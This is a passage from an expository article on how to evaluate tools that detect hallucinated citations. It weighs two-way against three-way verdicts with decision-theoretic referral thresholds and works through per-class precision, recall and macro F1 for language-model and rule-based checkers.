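The steady results of the two Claude models may mean that they judge unfamiliar papers better, or that they had already seen the records, because the real papers came from a public bibliography that could have been in their training data. All six models now have successors with later cutoffs, but some papers will always be too new for any given model. Searching only partly solves this because Semantic Scholar, CrossRef and OpenAlex can take weeks or months to add a new preprint.

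### A 17% "phantom" rate, withdrawn

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how far treating failures as fakes can distort a published figure. Its first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models were "phantoms", meaning that they led to no digital object. The second version, from November, withdraws that figure and puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%.

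The first audit extracted its references from PDF files. When the extracted text lost the space after a DOI, the program read the next characters as part of the DOI, could not find the resulting identifier and recorded it as hallucinated. It also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references. Of the 939 phantoms, 737 were labelled "Syntax Error", a category for text that the program could not parse.

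İlter traced all 939 back to the authors' source files:

| What the "phantom" was | Number |
|---|---|
| A reference that leads to the cited work | 652 |
| A real work with faulty details, a non-academic source, or an entry the new audit could not check | 42 |
| A reference that needed review by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| No matching entry in any reference list | 208 |

The first audit put 1,780 of its 5,514 citations in an "unknown" category, but this didn't prevent the error because the parsing failures were counted as "phantom". The first version even presented 17.0% as a lower bound, on the grounds that some of the unknown citations were probably phantoms too.

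The new audit reads the source files directly and separates "not found" from "not checked", which covers failed lookups and entries with too little text to search. Hand review identified 13 fabricated references among 9,012, and none had been among the 939 phantoms. Nine were in papers from which the first audit had extracted no citations.

Even with cleaner data, neither default would have worked well. The automatic part of the new audit left 326 doubtful references. For 49 of them, it found no record or an identifier that belonged to a different work, and for the other 277 it found only a partial title match. Calling all 326 fabricated would have been wrong at least 309 times. Flagging only the 49 would have caught five of the 13 fabrications, because the other eight resembled real works with slightly wrong titles.

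An AI assistant prepared the verdicts and İlter reviewed them without an independent second coder, so the count of 13 could change. Four references remained unresolved, but even if all four were fabricated, the rate would be only 0.19%.

### Tests that reduce several verdicts to two

In Badalova and Mayr's test, the five checkers flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references. That looks very poor, but the counts leave out detail that four of the five tools report. CheckIfExist distinguishes a partial match from a mismatch, Hallucinator separates "not found" from "mismatch", HalRef gives a hallucination score, and RefChecker lists warnings separately from errors.

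The test reduced all of this to "flagged" or "accepted". CheckIfExist flagged 34 sound references, but the published counts do not show how many were only partial matches. Badalova and Mayr's figures are a fair guide to how much checking a cautious user would have to do, but they don't show how often the tools called a real work fake.

The same question arises with GPTZero's Hallucination Check, a commercial tool that several conferences use. Li and colleagues list it among the systems that do not separate unresolved evidence from fabrication, and Shi and colleagues scored it as a two-way checker. The company's own report, which is undated, gives a different picture. Shmatko and Esau, in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, describe five verdicts:

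| Verdict | When the tool gives it |
|---|---|
| Exist | The title and authors match a source, or the title and a link or DOI match where authors are missing |
| Exist with minor issues | The source is real, but a detail such as the year is wrong |
| Fake | Mainly when the title or authors do not match, or when the citation is only a link and the link is dead |
| Unknown | The tool cannot complete the check, for example because the source is unpublished or temporarily unavailable |
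| Unsure | The citation fits none of the other four |

By this account GPTZero is not a two-way checker, but it still labels some unsettled cases "fake". The clearest example is a dead link, because the web page may have disappeared after an author cited it. It is harder to predict how GPTZero would label a real paper that no index lists. If the closest result is a different paper, the titles do not match and the rule for "fake" applies. If the search finds nothing, "unknown" or "unsure" seems more likely.

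Published error rates for the tool differ widely. In the company's own test, Shmatko and Esau ran it on 419 citations of real works from peer-reviewed papers, and it called two fake, or 0.5%. In Shi and colleagues' test, it flagged 1,358 of 2,889 real references, or 47%. Reducing the tool's verdicts to two probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if we count everything except a match as "fake", the error rate in the company's test is 30 of 419, or 7%.

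The choice of references seems to matter more. Shi and colleagues measured 17% for the same tool on a second set of real references, taken from clean bibliographic records. GPTZero may also have changed between the tests, and the company was evaluating its own product. An independent test that reported all five verdicts would be more informative than either figure.

### The case for two verdicts

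Two verdicts are simple, and a person may review every flag anyway. Editors understand "real" and "hallucinated" without explanation, but "uncertain" means something different in almost every tool that uses it.

Two classes are enough for some purposes, such as estimating how common hallucinated citations are. Zhao and colleagues sort titles only into matched and unmatched, then subtract the earlier rate of unmatched titles from the later one. This cancels out real works that no database lists, provided that the share of such works stays constant.

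Two large conferences have relied on human review. The machine learning conference ICLR (2026) ran an automatic checker on its submissions and found a "significant false positive rate". For example, the checker flagged references to papers in other languages when authors had translated the titles into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, looked at the flagged references, and then the programme chairs checked all of them again. At least three people reviewed each affected paper before any rejection, and authors could appeal. The language-processing conference ACL followed a similar procedure in 2026, with experts reviewing every flag, and rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

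This addresses the worry about false accusations well, as long as the reviewers have enough time. Neither conference has said how many flags its reviewers overturned, so it is hard to judge how much work the false alarms caused. A small journal could not easily have three people look at every flagged paper.

Human review helps much less with hallucinated references that the checker passes as real, because nobody looks at those. Human review is therefore better suited to checkers that call unsettled references hallucinated, which also produce the most flags to review.

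Reviewers also need to know why the checker flagged a reference. If a record lists different authors, they can compare the two lists in a minute. If the search found nothing, they may have to look for the work in printed proceedings or in another language. A two-way checker can attach its evidence to each verdict, as CiteAudit does with its short notes, so that reviewers can separate contradicted references from unsettled ones. But when a journal rejects papers automatically, or an audit only counts the flags, nobody reads the notes, and every unsettled reference keeps the checker's default label.

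## When a third verdict is better than a forced choice

An editor faced with an unsettled reference can accept the checker's default label or ask a person to look. The argument for a third verdict is that the look is sometimes worth its price. It rests on three premises:

- The evidence available to a checker leaves some references unsettled.
- A wrong verdict costs more than a check by a person.
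- The checker can pick out the references that need one.

Some references almost certainly can't be settled, since some real conference papers appear in no database. Arithmetic can show whether a check by a person is worth its cost. The premise that tools can pick out the right references to send to a person is the weakest of the three, and whether it holds depends heavily on the tool.

### What a review is worth

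Let p be the probability that a reference is hallucinated, given everything the checker found. Let a be the cost of a false accusation, m the cost of a miss and r the cost of a review by a person. Correct verdicts cost nothing, and for now the reviewer always finds the right answer. The expected costs are then:

- Call the reference hallucinated: (1 − p) × a
- Call it real: p × m
- Refer it to a person: r

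Referring costs less than "real" when r < pm, which means p > r/m. It costs less than "hallucinated" when r < (1 − p)a, which means p < 1 − r/a. The checker should therefore refer the reference when

r/m < p < 1 − r/a.

This band exists only if r/m is smaller than 1 − r/a, which rearranges to r < am/(a + m). If r is larger than that, a forced choice is better for every reference. A checker with only two verdicts should flag a reference when p is above a/(a + m), the point at which both verdicts have the same expected cost.

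Suppose that a false accusation costs 50 times as much as a review and a miss 10 times as much, so a = 50, m = 10 and r = 1. The band runs from 0.10 to 0.98, whereas a forced choice flags everything above 0.83. For some values of p, the expected costs are:

| p | Call it real | Call it hallucinated | Refer it | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 47.5 | 1 | Real |
| 0.30 | 3 | 35 | 1 | Refer |
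| 0.80 | 8 | 10 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.90 | 9 | 5 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 1 | Hallucinated |

At these costs, a two-way checker has to pass a reference that is 80% likely to be hallucinated, because a 20% chance of a false accusation is worse than an 80% chance of a miss. Sending the reference for review instead cuts the expected cost from 8 to 1. Review saves the most when the probability of hallucination is about 0.83, where passing and flagging both have an expected cost of 8.33. A review that costs more than 8.33 is therefore never worthwhile.

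The costs are value judgements, and people will disagree about them. Kim and colleagues consider a fabrication that reaches print usually worse than a false alarm. The example ranks these costs the other way, but they have in mind a false alarm that a reviewer can dismiss, where a flag leads to a review rather than an accusation. With the two costs swapped (a = 10, m = 50), the band runs from 0.02 to 0.90, and a forced choice flags above 0.17.

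If people review every flag, as at ICLR and ACL, a "hallucinated" verdict carries the same loss r whether it is right or wrong. The rule then has a single threshold, r/m, and a person reviews every reference whose probability of being hallucinated is above it. A separate "uncertain" verdict may tell the reviewer what to look for, but it doesn't change which references get a review. It matters much more when a "hallucinated" verdict takes effect without review, for instance when a journal rejects papers automatically.

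Reviewers also fail to settle some cases. Suppose that a review succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves p unchanged, so that the editor still has to choose. Referral then costs r plus (1 − q) times the lower of the two forced verdicts' costs. Referral is worthwhile only if r/q is below that lower cost, so r/q replaces r in the rule. If half the reviews succeed, the band in the example shrinks to 0.20–0.96, and if none do, it disappears. The argument for referral therefore depends on references that the checker cannot settle but a person probably can. A review doesn't help with a case that nobody can settle, though "uncertain" may still be the honest answer.

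### Chow's rule and three-way decisions

The rule is much older than citation checkers. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should withhold its answer. Computer scientists call this a reject option, where "reject" means declining to classify the item. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) gives Chow's rule in its usual form: a classifier should withhold its answer if the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − λ. If every error has a penalty of 1, λ is the penalty for withholding. This is the band above with a = m = 1 and r = λ. The band disappears when λ reaches 0.5, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

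Yao's theory of three-way decisions has three actions (accept, defer and reject) and allows a different loss for each combination of action and truth. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, uses it to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask a question or refuse. Applied to citations, it lets the cost of a review depend on what the reviewer finds. Write r_R for the cost of reviewing a real reference and r_H for a hallucinated one. Yao's thresholds then become

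r_R / (r_R + m − r_H) < p < (a − r_R) / (a − r_R + r_H),

which reduces to the earlier band when the two review costs are equal. They often won't be. A reviewer who finds the work can stop, but someone looking for a work that doesn't exist has to keep searching until further effort seems pointless. If that takes three times as long (r_R = 1, r_H = 3), the band in the example narrows slightly, to 0.125–0.94.

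In some versions of the theory, deferring means gathering more information before deciding again. Derner's robot asks its question, reads the reply and then chooses between executing and refusing. A citation checker could likewise pass a doubtful reference to a slower, more expensive program before referring it to a person.

### Ambiguity and novelty

A checker may be unsure because the evidence points both ways or because it has hardly any evidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), makes a similar distinction. In ambiguity rejection, a model withholds its answer where it cannot learn the correct relation between an item's features and its label, for example because the classes overlap. In novelty rejection, it withholds its answer because the item is too unlike its training data.

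"Kate" for "Katherine" is a case of ambiguity, because the evidence fits both a nickname and a different person. A paper published after a language model's training data ends is a case of novelty. A real paper that no database lists is also closer to novelty, although a program that searches databases doesn't rely on training examples in the same way. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that more data of the same kind often fails to resolve an ambiguity. A newer index, however, may well resolve a case of novelty.

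A single probability can hide this difference, since p can be 0.5 in both cases. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues separate them with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels. For each possible label, the method provisionally gives it to the new item and measures how strange the result looks beside examples with known labels. It keeps every label that doesn't look too strange. With two classes there are three outcomes:

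| Labels kept | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One | The item fits one class | Give that verdict |
| Both | The item fits either class | Withhold: ambiguity |
| None | The item fits neither class | Withhold: novelty |

The user chooses an error rate, such as 5%, and the method guarantees that the set omits the true label no more often than that. But the guarantee covers all the sets, and a checker's users see only the single-label ones as verdicts. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so if half the references get both labels and none get an empty set, all the errors fall on the other half, and up to 10% of the verdicts can be wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used incorrect formulas for the error rate among single-label sets.

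The guarantee also assumes that new items come from the same mixture as the old ones. That may not hold when a checker tuned on papers from 2021 to 2023 is used on papers from 2026, so the method could be least reliable for the references that most need checking.

### Can a checker pick out the doubtful cases?

The reminder about training cutoffs that Kim and colleagues added to their prompt shows how much the answer varies between language models. They tried it on four models, with 448 newer references, mostly dated 2024 and 2025, and 150 from 2021–2023. The results, from mid-2026, were:

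| Model | False positive rate on newer papers, usual prompt | Same, with the reminder | UNCERTAIN on newer references, with the reminder | UNCERTAIN on older references, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

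The two zeros rest on few verdicts, since GPT-5.1 judged only about 25 of the 448 newer references and Qwen3 only about one. Both also abstained on most of the older references. Gemini's few UNCERTAIN answers fell mainly on newer references, but it still flagged nearly half the real papers it judged. Only Sonnet 4.6 usefully reduced false flags while abstaining on few older references.

A simple program could be an alternative even to Sonnet. It would compare the year in each reference with the model's cutoff and send everything newer for review, without using the model's verdict. Sonnet's advantage over that program is that it sent only about half the newer references for review.

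A model can also have a low false positive rate without abstaining on papers it cannot recall. Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked who wrote them. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers. In a separate check, it labelled 92% of them hallucinated and never returned UNCERTAIN. Claude Opus 4.7 recalled 29% and abstained on only 1%, yet it passed 84% of the papers it could not recall.

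Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that Opus judges unfamiliar papers well, but the test contained only real papers, so a model that called everything real would have scored even better. The 448-reference test is more reassuring, because Opus caught 72% of the hallucinated references in it. A third verdict did not account for Opus's success in either test.

Prompt wording alone also changes how often a model abstains. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt on the same 150 references. Sonnet 4.6 answered UNCERTAIN for 2.0% of them under two versions and for 8.7% when the prompt encouraged abstention. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 0% under the usual prompt to 19.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never abstained.

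The encouragement also changed Sonnet's other verdicts. Its rates work out to roughly these counts:

| Prompt | Real references flagged | Hallucinated references passed | UNCERTAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Encouraging abstention | 1 | 24 | 13 |

The new prompt produced only six more abstentions but 17 more misses, so it evidently made Sonnet more willing to call a reference real as well as to abstain. An instruction to be cautious doesn't specify which mistake to avoid, and whether this one helped depends on how the mistakes are weighted. With weights of 50 for a false accusation, 10 for a miss and 1 for a review, the total penalty falls from 477 to about 300. With the first two weights swapped, it rises from 437 to about 1,200.

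A fixed prompt doesn't guarantee stable behaviour either. A controlled comparison of Sonnet 4.6's answers from May and September 2026 used the same model name, prompt and settings, but the labels agreed on only 75% of references. A threshold tuned on a model's answers may therefore be wrong a few months later.

A rule-based checker can abstain on a more stable basis, because it can test whether a record supports the reference. Kim and colleagues' bibtex-updater left 237 of 1,119 references uncertain and passed them to GPT-5.1. Together, the two programs wrongly flagged 3.9% of real references and caught 97.4% of hallucinated ones. When GPT-5.1 judged every reference, with bibtex-updater as an optional tool, it caught about as many hallucinated references (98.0%) but wrongly flagged 47.0% of real ones.

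This is weaker evidence for a third verdict than it first appears. GPT-5.1 called 226 of the 237 uncertain references hallucinated, and the published counts imply that at least 216 of the 237 were, so flagging them all without a second look would have worked about as well. The combination helped by keeping well-documented real papers away from GPT-5.1. In ordinary reference lists, where hallucinations are rare, a much larger share of the uncertain group would be real works, so a second look would matter more. The combined scores are also an upper bound, like all of bibtex-updater's results on HALLMARK.

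### Does "inconclusive" throw information away?

Even if a checker abstains on the right cases, the "uncertain" label may hide useful evidence. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, makes this objection to the "inconclusive" option in firearms examination, where examiners compare marks on cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. He imagines the evidence on a single scale, with overlapping ranges for same-gun and different-gun pairs. The examiner sets two cut-offs on the scale and reports "inconclusive" for any pair between them. The evidence for a pair just below the upper cut-off still favours a match, but the pair gets the same verdict as one in the middle.

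The examiner has also decided how strong the evidence must be before the court hears whether it suggests a match or a non-match. Albright thinks this decision belongs to the jury. He would require examiners to choose between a match and a non-match every time and rate their confidence on an eight-point scale. A test with known answers would then show how often each examiner is right at each level of confidence, which the court could use to interpret the examiner's opinion. In his modelled example, overall accuracy ranges from 72% to 93%, depending on confidence.

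Ji and colleagues' "undecided" label hid useful evidence in the same way, since most of the texts that carried it were machine-written.

Albright's scheme depends on a given level of confidence being as reliable in real casework as it was in the test. He uses a model to show that the scheme could fail if examiners learned their confidence levels on fresh cartridge cases and then had to judge corroded ones. He hopes experienced examiners would adjust, as eyewitnesses seem to when viewing conditions vary, but acknowledges that this needs testing. GPT-5.1 failed to adjust to papers newer than its training data, which gives some reason to doubt that examiners would.

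Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?*, had already defended the option against earlier critics, who called it broad and imprecise. They assign a value of 1 to a correct identification or exclusion, 0 to a wrong one and α to "inconclusive", whatever the truth turns out to be. If P is the probability that the suspect left the mark, the expected values are:

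- Identification: P
- Exclusion: 1 − P
- Inconclusive: α

"Inconclusive" is therefore the best decision when P lies between 1 − α and α. This is Chow's rule again, with 1 − α as the penalty for withholding an answer.

To find α, the examiner compares a guaranteed "inconclusive" with a gamble that gives a correct identification with probability α and a false one otherwise. An examiner who would accept the gamble only if the risk of a false identification were at most 1% has α = 0.99, and should answer "inconclusive" for every P between 0.01 and 0.99. Removing the "inconclusive" option would make sense only if α were below 0.5, which means accepting a gamble that is more likely than not to identify the wrong person. Biedermann and colleagues can't imagine a criminal case in which that would be defensible.

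This answers the charge of vagueness, because "inconclusive" is defined as exactly as the other two decisions once P and α are given. It doesn't answer Albright's objection, because a precise definition can still put P = 0.02 and P = 0.98 under the same label. Examiners may also use different values of α without stating them, and readers of a report can't recover P from the label.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both would give the court graded evidence and let it decide how much is enough. Biedermann and colleagues advise forensic scientists not to report any of the three conclusions, because choosing among them requires value judgements outside the scientists' expertise. Instead, scientists should report how strongly the findings support each possibility. Albright would still have the examiner name the more likely answer.

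### When a score serves better than three labels

A citation checker can instead give a graded answer by reporting p itself, which is better when its users weigh errors and referrals differently. An author checking a draft can dismiss a false flag in a few minutes, so perhaps a = 2, with m = 10 and r = 1 as before. The author's band then runs from 0.10 to 0.50, while the editor's runs from 0.10 to 0.98. If p = 0.7, the author's checker should flag the reference and the editor's should refer it. A tool that returns only one of three labels applies the same values of a, m and r to both users.

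Scores also help when there isn't time to review everything. With the editor's costs, a review saves the most for references near p = 0.83, so it is better to start with those than with the ones with the highest p. Anyone estimating how common hallucinated citations are can also add up the probabilities instead of deciding how to count an "uncertain" group.

All of this requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 70% of references with p = 0.7 should be hallucinated. Kim and colleagues measured calibration by grouping verdicts by the tool's stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share of correct verdicts. The average gap was 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 40 for bibtex-updater. Even a 4-point gap is large when the upper threshold is 0.98. Over half the references in that test were hallucinated, so probabilities calibrated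 on it would also be much too high for ordinary papers unless corrected for the lower base rate there.

Many scores are also coarse. Most of the models in Kim and colleagues' threshold test used only a few confidence values, so moving the threshold changed little. Suppose a checker's "hallucinated" verdicts are right 95% of the time and all come with the same confidence. With an upper threshold of 0.98, they all go to a reviewer, and the checker never flags anything. Derner found the same effect in robots. When the estimate came only from a vote among ten sampled answers, which were often unanimous, two of six model configurations never carried out even a clear instruction.

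Telling a language model the penalties and letting it choose is simpler, but it seems to work less well. Derner cites studies in which stating the penalties for errors barely changed how often models abstained, or moved them only part of the way towards the best policy. His own system combines the vote with the model's graded ratings, converts them into calibrated probabilities and applies the penalties outside the model. On household instructions, it incurred significantly lower penalties than simpler methods, including a prompt that stated the penalties, in all 18 comparisons. In new settings, the advantage was significant in 19 of 36 comparisons. The system needed eleven model responses per decision instead of one, and the tests used three small models, so the result may not carry over to citation checking.

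Three labels are better than a forced choice when a tool has a sound rule for abstaining but no trustworthy probability. bibtex-updater's confidence values were the worst calibrated in Kim and colleagues' main comparison, yet its statuses are informative. It marked 147 references "unconfirmed" and 146 "swapped authors", and an editor can act on either status without knowing the probability.

A score also can't replace the reason for a verdict. A nickname, a missing page range and a database that failed to respond could all lead a checker to report p = 0.5, but an editor needs to handle each one differently.

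## Precision, recall and F1 for each verdict

A checker with three verdicts can make six kinds of mistake, compared with two for a checker with two verdicts. For example, it can label an uncertain reference real or hallucinated, and the difference matters a great deal to the paper's author. Accuracy counts all six kinds together. Precision, recall and F1 for each verdict separate some of them, but only the full table of results shows each kind separately.

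### The three-by-three table

Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the 2,450 references of their benchmark in BibTeX, a format that stores each field separately, so there was no PDF to parse. The results, from about May 2026, were:

| Label in the benchmark | Verdict REAL | Verdict POTENTIAL | Verdict HALLUCINATED | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **REAL** | 958 | 5 | 60 | 1,023 |
| **POTENTIAL** | 19 | 78 | 174 | 271 |
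| **HALLUCINATED** | 36 | 2 | 1,118 | 1,156 |
| **Total** | 1,013 | 85 | 1,352 | 2,450 |

The 2,154 correct verdicts lie on the diagonal, for an accuracy of 87.9%. The POTENTIAL row contains 91 name variants such as "Kate" for "Katherine" (code P1) and 180 real papers with an invented detail that no source records (P3). The benchmark has no entries for non-academic sources (P2).

To get precision and recall from a table with three verdicts, we take one verdict at a time as the positive result and merge the other two. This is the one-against-the-rest method. Precision is then the correct share of a column, and recall is the correct share of a row. For POTENTIAL:

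- Precision = 78 / 85 = 91.8%
- Recall = 78 / 271 = 28.8%
- F1 = 2 × 78 / (85 + 271) = 43.8%

The last line is the usual harmonic mean, rearranged so that it needs only the correct verdicts, the column total and the row total. Li and colleagues report these figures for all three verdicts:

| Verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | 94.6% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| POTENTIAL | 91.8% | 28.8% | 43.8% |
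| HALLUCINATED | 82.7% | 96.7% | 89.2% |

GPT-5.5 correctly classified fewer than three in ten of the POTENTIAL references. This has little effect on its accuracy, because they make up only 11% of the benchmark. A checker that got every POTENTIAL reference wrong and everything else right would have an accuracy of 88.9%, slightly higher than GPT-5.5's.

"False positive" meant a real reference that the checker flagged when there were only two verdicts, but with three its meaning depends on the verdict being scored. A false positive for POTENTIAL doesn't accuse anyone of fabricating a reference. Every mistake also appears twice in the counts. When GPT-5.5 called a real reference hallucinated, the error was a false negative for REAL and a false positive for HALLUCINATED.

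F1 is less informative than precision and recall because it doesn't show which of the two is low, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. A checker that gave the verdict POTENTIAL to 966 references, including all 271 for which it is correct, would have 100% recall, 28.1% precision and an F1 of 43.8%, the same F1 as GPT-5.5. An editor who reviews every POTENTIAL verdict would have to look at 966 references with this checker and 85 with GPT-5.5.

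### Two models that fail in opposite directions

Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested with the same instructions, did even worse on the POTENTIAL references:

| Label in the benchmark | Verdict REAL | Verdict POTENTIAL | Verdict HALLUCINATED | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **REAL** | 905 | 92 | 26 | 1,023 |
| **POTENTIAL** | 213 | 43 | 15 | 271 |
| **HALLUCINATED** | 448 | 173 | 535 | 1,156 |

Gemini's recall on POTENTIAL was 15.9%, lower than GPT-5.5's. The two models also made different errors, which recall alone doesn't show. In the middle rows of the two tables, GPT-5.5 called 174 of the 271 POTENTIAL references hallucinated, while Gemini called 213 of them real.

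GPT-5.5 and Gemini would also need different fixes. GPT-5.5 seems to treat details it cannot confirm as wrong, so it needs a rule that separates missing evidence from contradicting evidence. That rule would do little for Gemini, which also passed 448 of the 1,156 hallucinated references as real, because Gemini first has to detect that a detail is unconfirmed. An instruction to be more lenient might help GPT-5.5 but would make Gemini worse.

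Gemini's failure is worse than GPT-5.5's. There are only 91 name variants, so at least 83 of the 174 references that GPT-5.5 labelled hallucinated must have been P3 entries, which contain an invented detail. GPT-5.5 was right about those references, though it had no record to prove it. By the same arithmetic, at least 122 of the 213 references that Gemini labelled real contained an invented detail, so those verdicts were wrong about both the reference and the evidence.

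Gemini's precision on POTENTIAL is only 14.0%, since 265 of its 308 POTENTIAL verdicts were wrong. Of those 265 references, 173 were hallucinated, and a person reviewing them would probably have caught many. The other 92 were sound references, each of which would have taken a person's time to review. Low precision on the middle verdict can therefore be tolerable if a person reviews every uncertain case, but it is much harder to excuse on HALLUCINATED.

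### The same weakness in legal claims

Models also struggle with the middle verdict when no database is involved. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models could tell if a court decision supports a claim that cites it. They built 3,396 claims from decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals and labelled each one Supported, Refuted or Not Found. To make the Not Found claims, they had a language model add material such as a plausible precedent that the decision never cites. The models being tested received the full text of each decision, so they could confirm that something was missing by reading to the end.

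Across seven models, the verdicts divided as follows:

| Label | Correct verdict | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Not Found** | 79.2% | Supported 15.4%, Refuted 5.4% |
| **Refuted** | 94.3% | Supported 4.3%, Not Found 1.4% |
| **Supported** | 97.8% | Refuted 2.0%, Not Found 0.2% |

Here the typical mistake, like Gemini's, is to accept the claim. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had 81% accuracy but only 45% recall on Not Found claims, and it labelled 49% of those claims Supported. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had 95% recall, so the weakness is not inherent in language models.

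Some of these answers count as errors only because the labelling is strict. One decision upheld a conviction under a section of New York's traffic law without describing the offence, and the test claim described the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Models often labelled the claim Supported, apparently using information from outside the decision about what the section covers. Demir and Canbaz count this as a mistake because the description is not in the decision, though a lawyer might accept the answer.

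### Macro averages

People who compare many checkers usually want one number for each. Accuracy is one candidate. Another is macro-averaged F1, the plain mean of the F1 scores:

macro F1 = (F1 for REAL + F1 for POTENTIAL + F1 for HALLUCINATED) / 3

For GPT-5.5 this is (94.1 + 43.8 + 89.2) / 3 = 75.7%, twelve points below its accuracy. The following accuracies and macro averages, calculated from Li and colleagues' counts, also refer to the BibTeX test:

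| Checker | Accuracy | Macro F1 | F1 for POTENTIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.9% | 75.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.3% | 69.2% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 48.8% | 14.9% |
| CiteTracer | 97.6% | 97.1% | 95.8% |

A gap between the first two columns is a warning that the tool performs badly on a small class, but it doesn't show which class or what went wrong.

Two other averages are common. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, so large classes again account for most of the score, and GPT-5.5 goes back up to 86.2%. Micro F1 adds up the counts for all classes before computing the score. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that micro F1 equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label, so reporting both adds no information. They are equal because each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative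 for another, which makes the total of each equal to the number of mistakes, here 296.

Even "macro F1" can refer to two formulas. Instead of averaging the per-class F1 scores, some researchers average precision and recall over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. GPT-5.5's average precision is 89.7% and its average recall 73.0%, so this version gives 80.5% instead of 75.7%. It lets high precision on POTENTIAL partly make up for low recall there, which the average of per-class F1 scores doesn't allow. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and can rank classifiers differently. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, read the overview papers of 42 recent language-processing competitions and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their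 measure.

Opitz explains that macro F1 treats all classes equally only in a loose sense, although people often choose it for that reason. The precision for one class depends on how many items of the other classes are in the test. If we doubled the number of POTENTIAL references in the benchmark and GPT-5.5 kept making the same proportion of mistakes, its precision on HALLUCINATED would fall from 82.7% to about 73%, but its recall on that class would stay the same. Recall is therefore the better figure to carry over to a different collection of references, while precision must be recalculated for each mix of classes.

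CiteCheck shows a similar but milder pattern, although its middle class marks partial errors rather than uncertainty. On 792 references, Khajavi and colleagues report an F1 of 86.1% for EXACT, 81.7% for MINOR and 98.3% for MAJOR. Their macro F1 of 88.7% is the plain mean of the three, so they used the first formula. The main results don't include counts, but the high F1 for MAJOR means that most of the confusion must be between EXACT and MINOR.

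### CiteTracer's own results

CiteTracer's scores are far more even, with an F1 of 97.0% for REAL, 95.8% for POTENTIAL and 98.5% for HALLUCINATED. It correctly labelled all 271 POTENTIAL references. Of its 60 mistakes, 58 were real references, of which it labelled 34 HALLUCINATED and 24 POTENTIAL. Li and colleagues trace most of these 58 to a single minor field, such as the publisher, that the matching rules failed to standardise. The other two mistakes were hallucinated references that it labelled REAL.

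When CiteTracer read the same references from PDF files, its F1 for HALLUCINATED fell only slightly, to 96.9%. But it called twice as many real references hallucinated, 69 instead of 34, which raised the share of real references misjudged this way from 3.3% to 6.8%. Authors would notice this change more than the small drop in F1 suggests.

CiteTracer's good result for POTENTIAL depends on using a separate judge for each class. After comparing the fields, it sends each doubtful reference to one of three language-model judges, each with instructions for one class. When Li and colleagues replaced them with a single general judge, F1 for POTENTIAL fell from 95.8% to 20.8%, less than half of GPT-5.5's score. Turning off web search lowered F1 by 13 to 17 points in every class, so missing evidence hurt all three verdicts about equally. The middle verdict evidently needs its own decision rules as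 well as a place on the list of permitted answers.

There are two reasons to discount the perfect recall. CiteTracer's judges apply the same definitions that Li and colleagues used to label the benchmark. CiteTracer also searches the bibliographic sources on which the P3 labels depend, which almost guarantees that it has the right evidence for a P3 verdict.

A second test also weakens the evidence against GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues built BIOMED-1K, a set of 1,000 biomedical references with the same classes, on which GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 92.8% for POTENTIAL. That is more than double its 43.8% on one collection of computer science references, and it isn't clear why. Newer models may do better on both sets.

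### Leaving out the hard cases

Li and colleagues also tested Hallucinator and GPTZero. They treated both as two-way checkers, which cannot label a reference POTENTIAL, so they scored them only on the REAL and HALLUCINATED references. This is understandable, because such a checker has an F1 of zero for POTENTIAL, and its macro F1 cannot exceed 67% however well it does on the other two classes.

But leaving out a row of the table also changes the columns. Recall for HALLUCINATED uses only the HALLUCINATED row, so it is still comparable, and on BibTeX input GPT-5.5's 96.7% is far ahead of Hallucinator's 24.5%. Precision uses the whole column. GPT-5.5's includes 174 mistakes on POTENTIAL references, a kind of mistake that Hallucinator had no chance to make. Removing the POTENTIAL row for everyone gives these figures, of which the last column is a recalculation from the published counts:

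| Checker | Precision on HALLUCINATED, as published | The same, without POTENTIAL references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.9% | 95.4% |
| CiteTracer | 97.1% | 97.1% |
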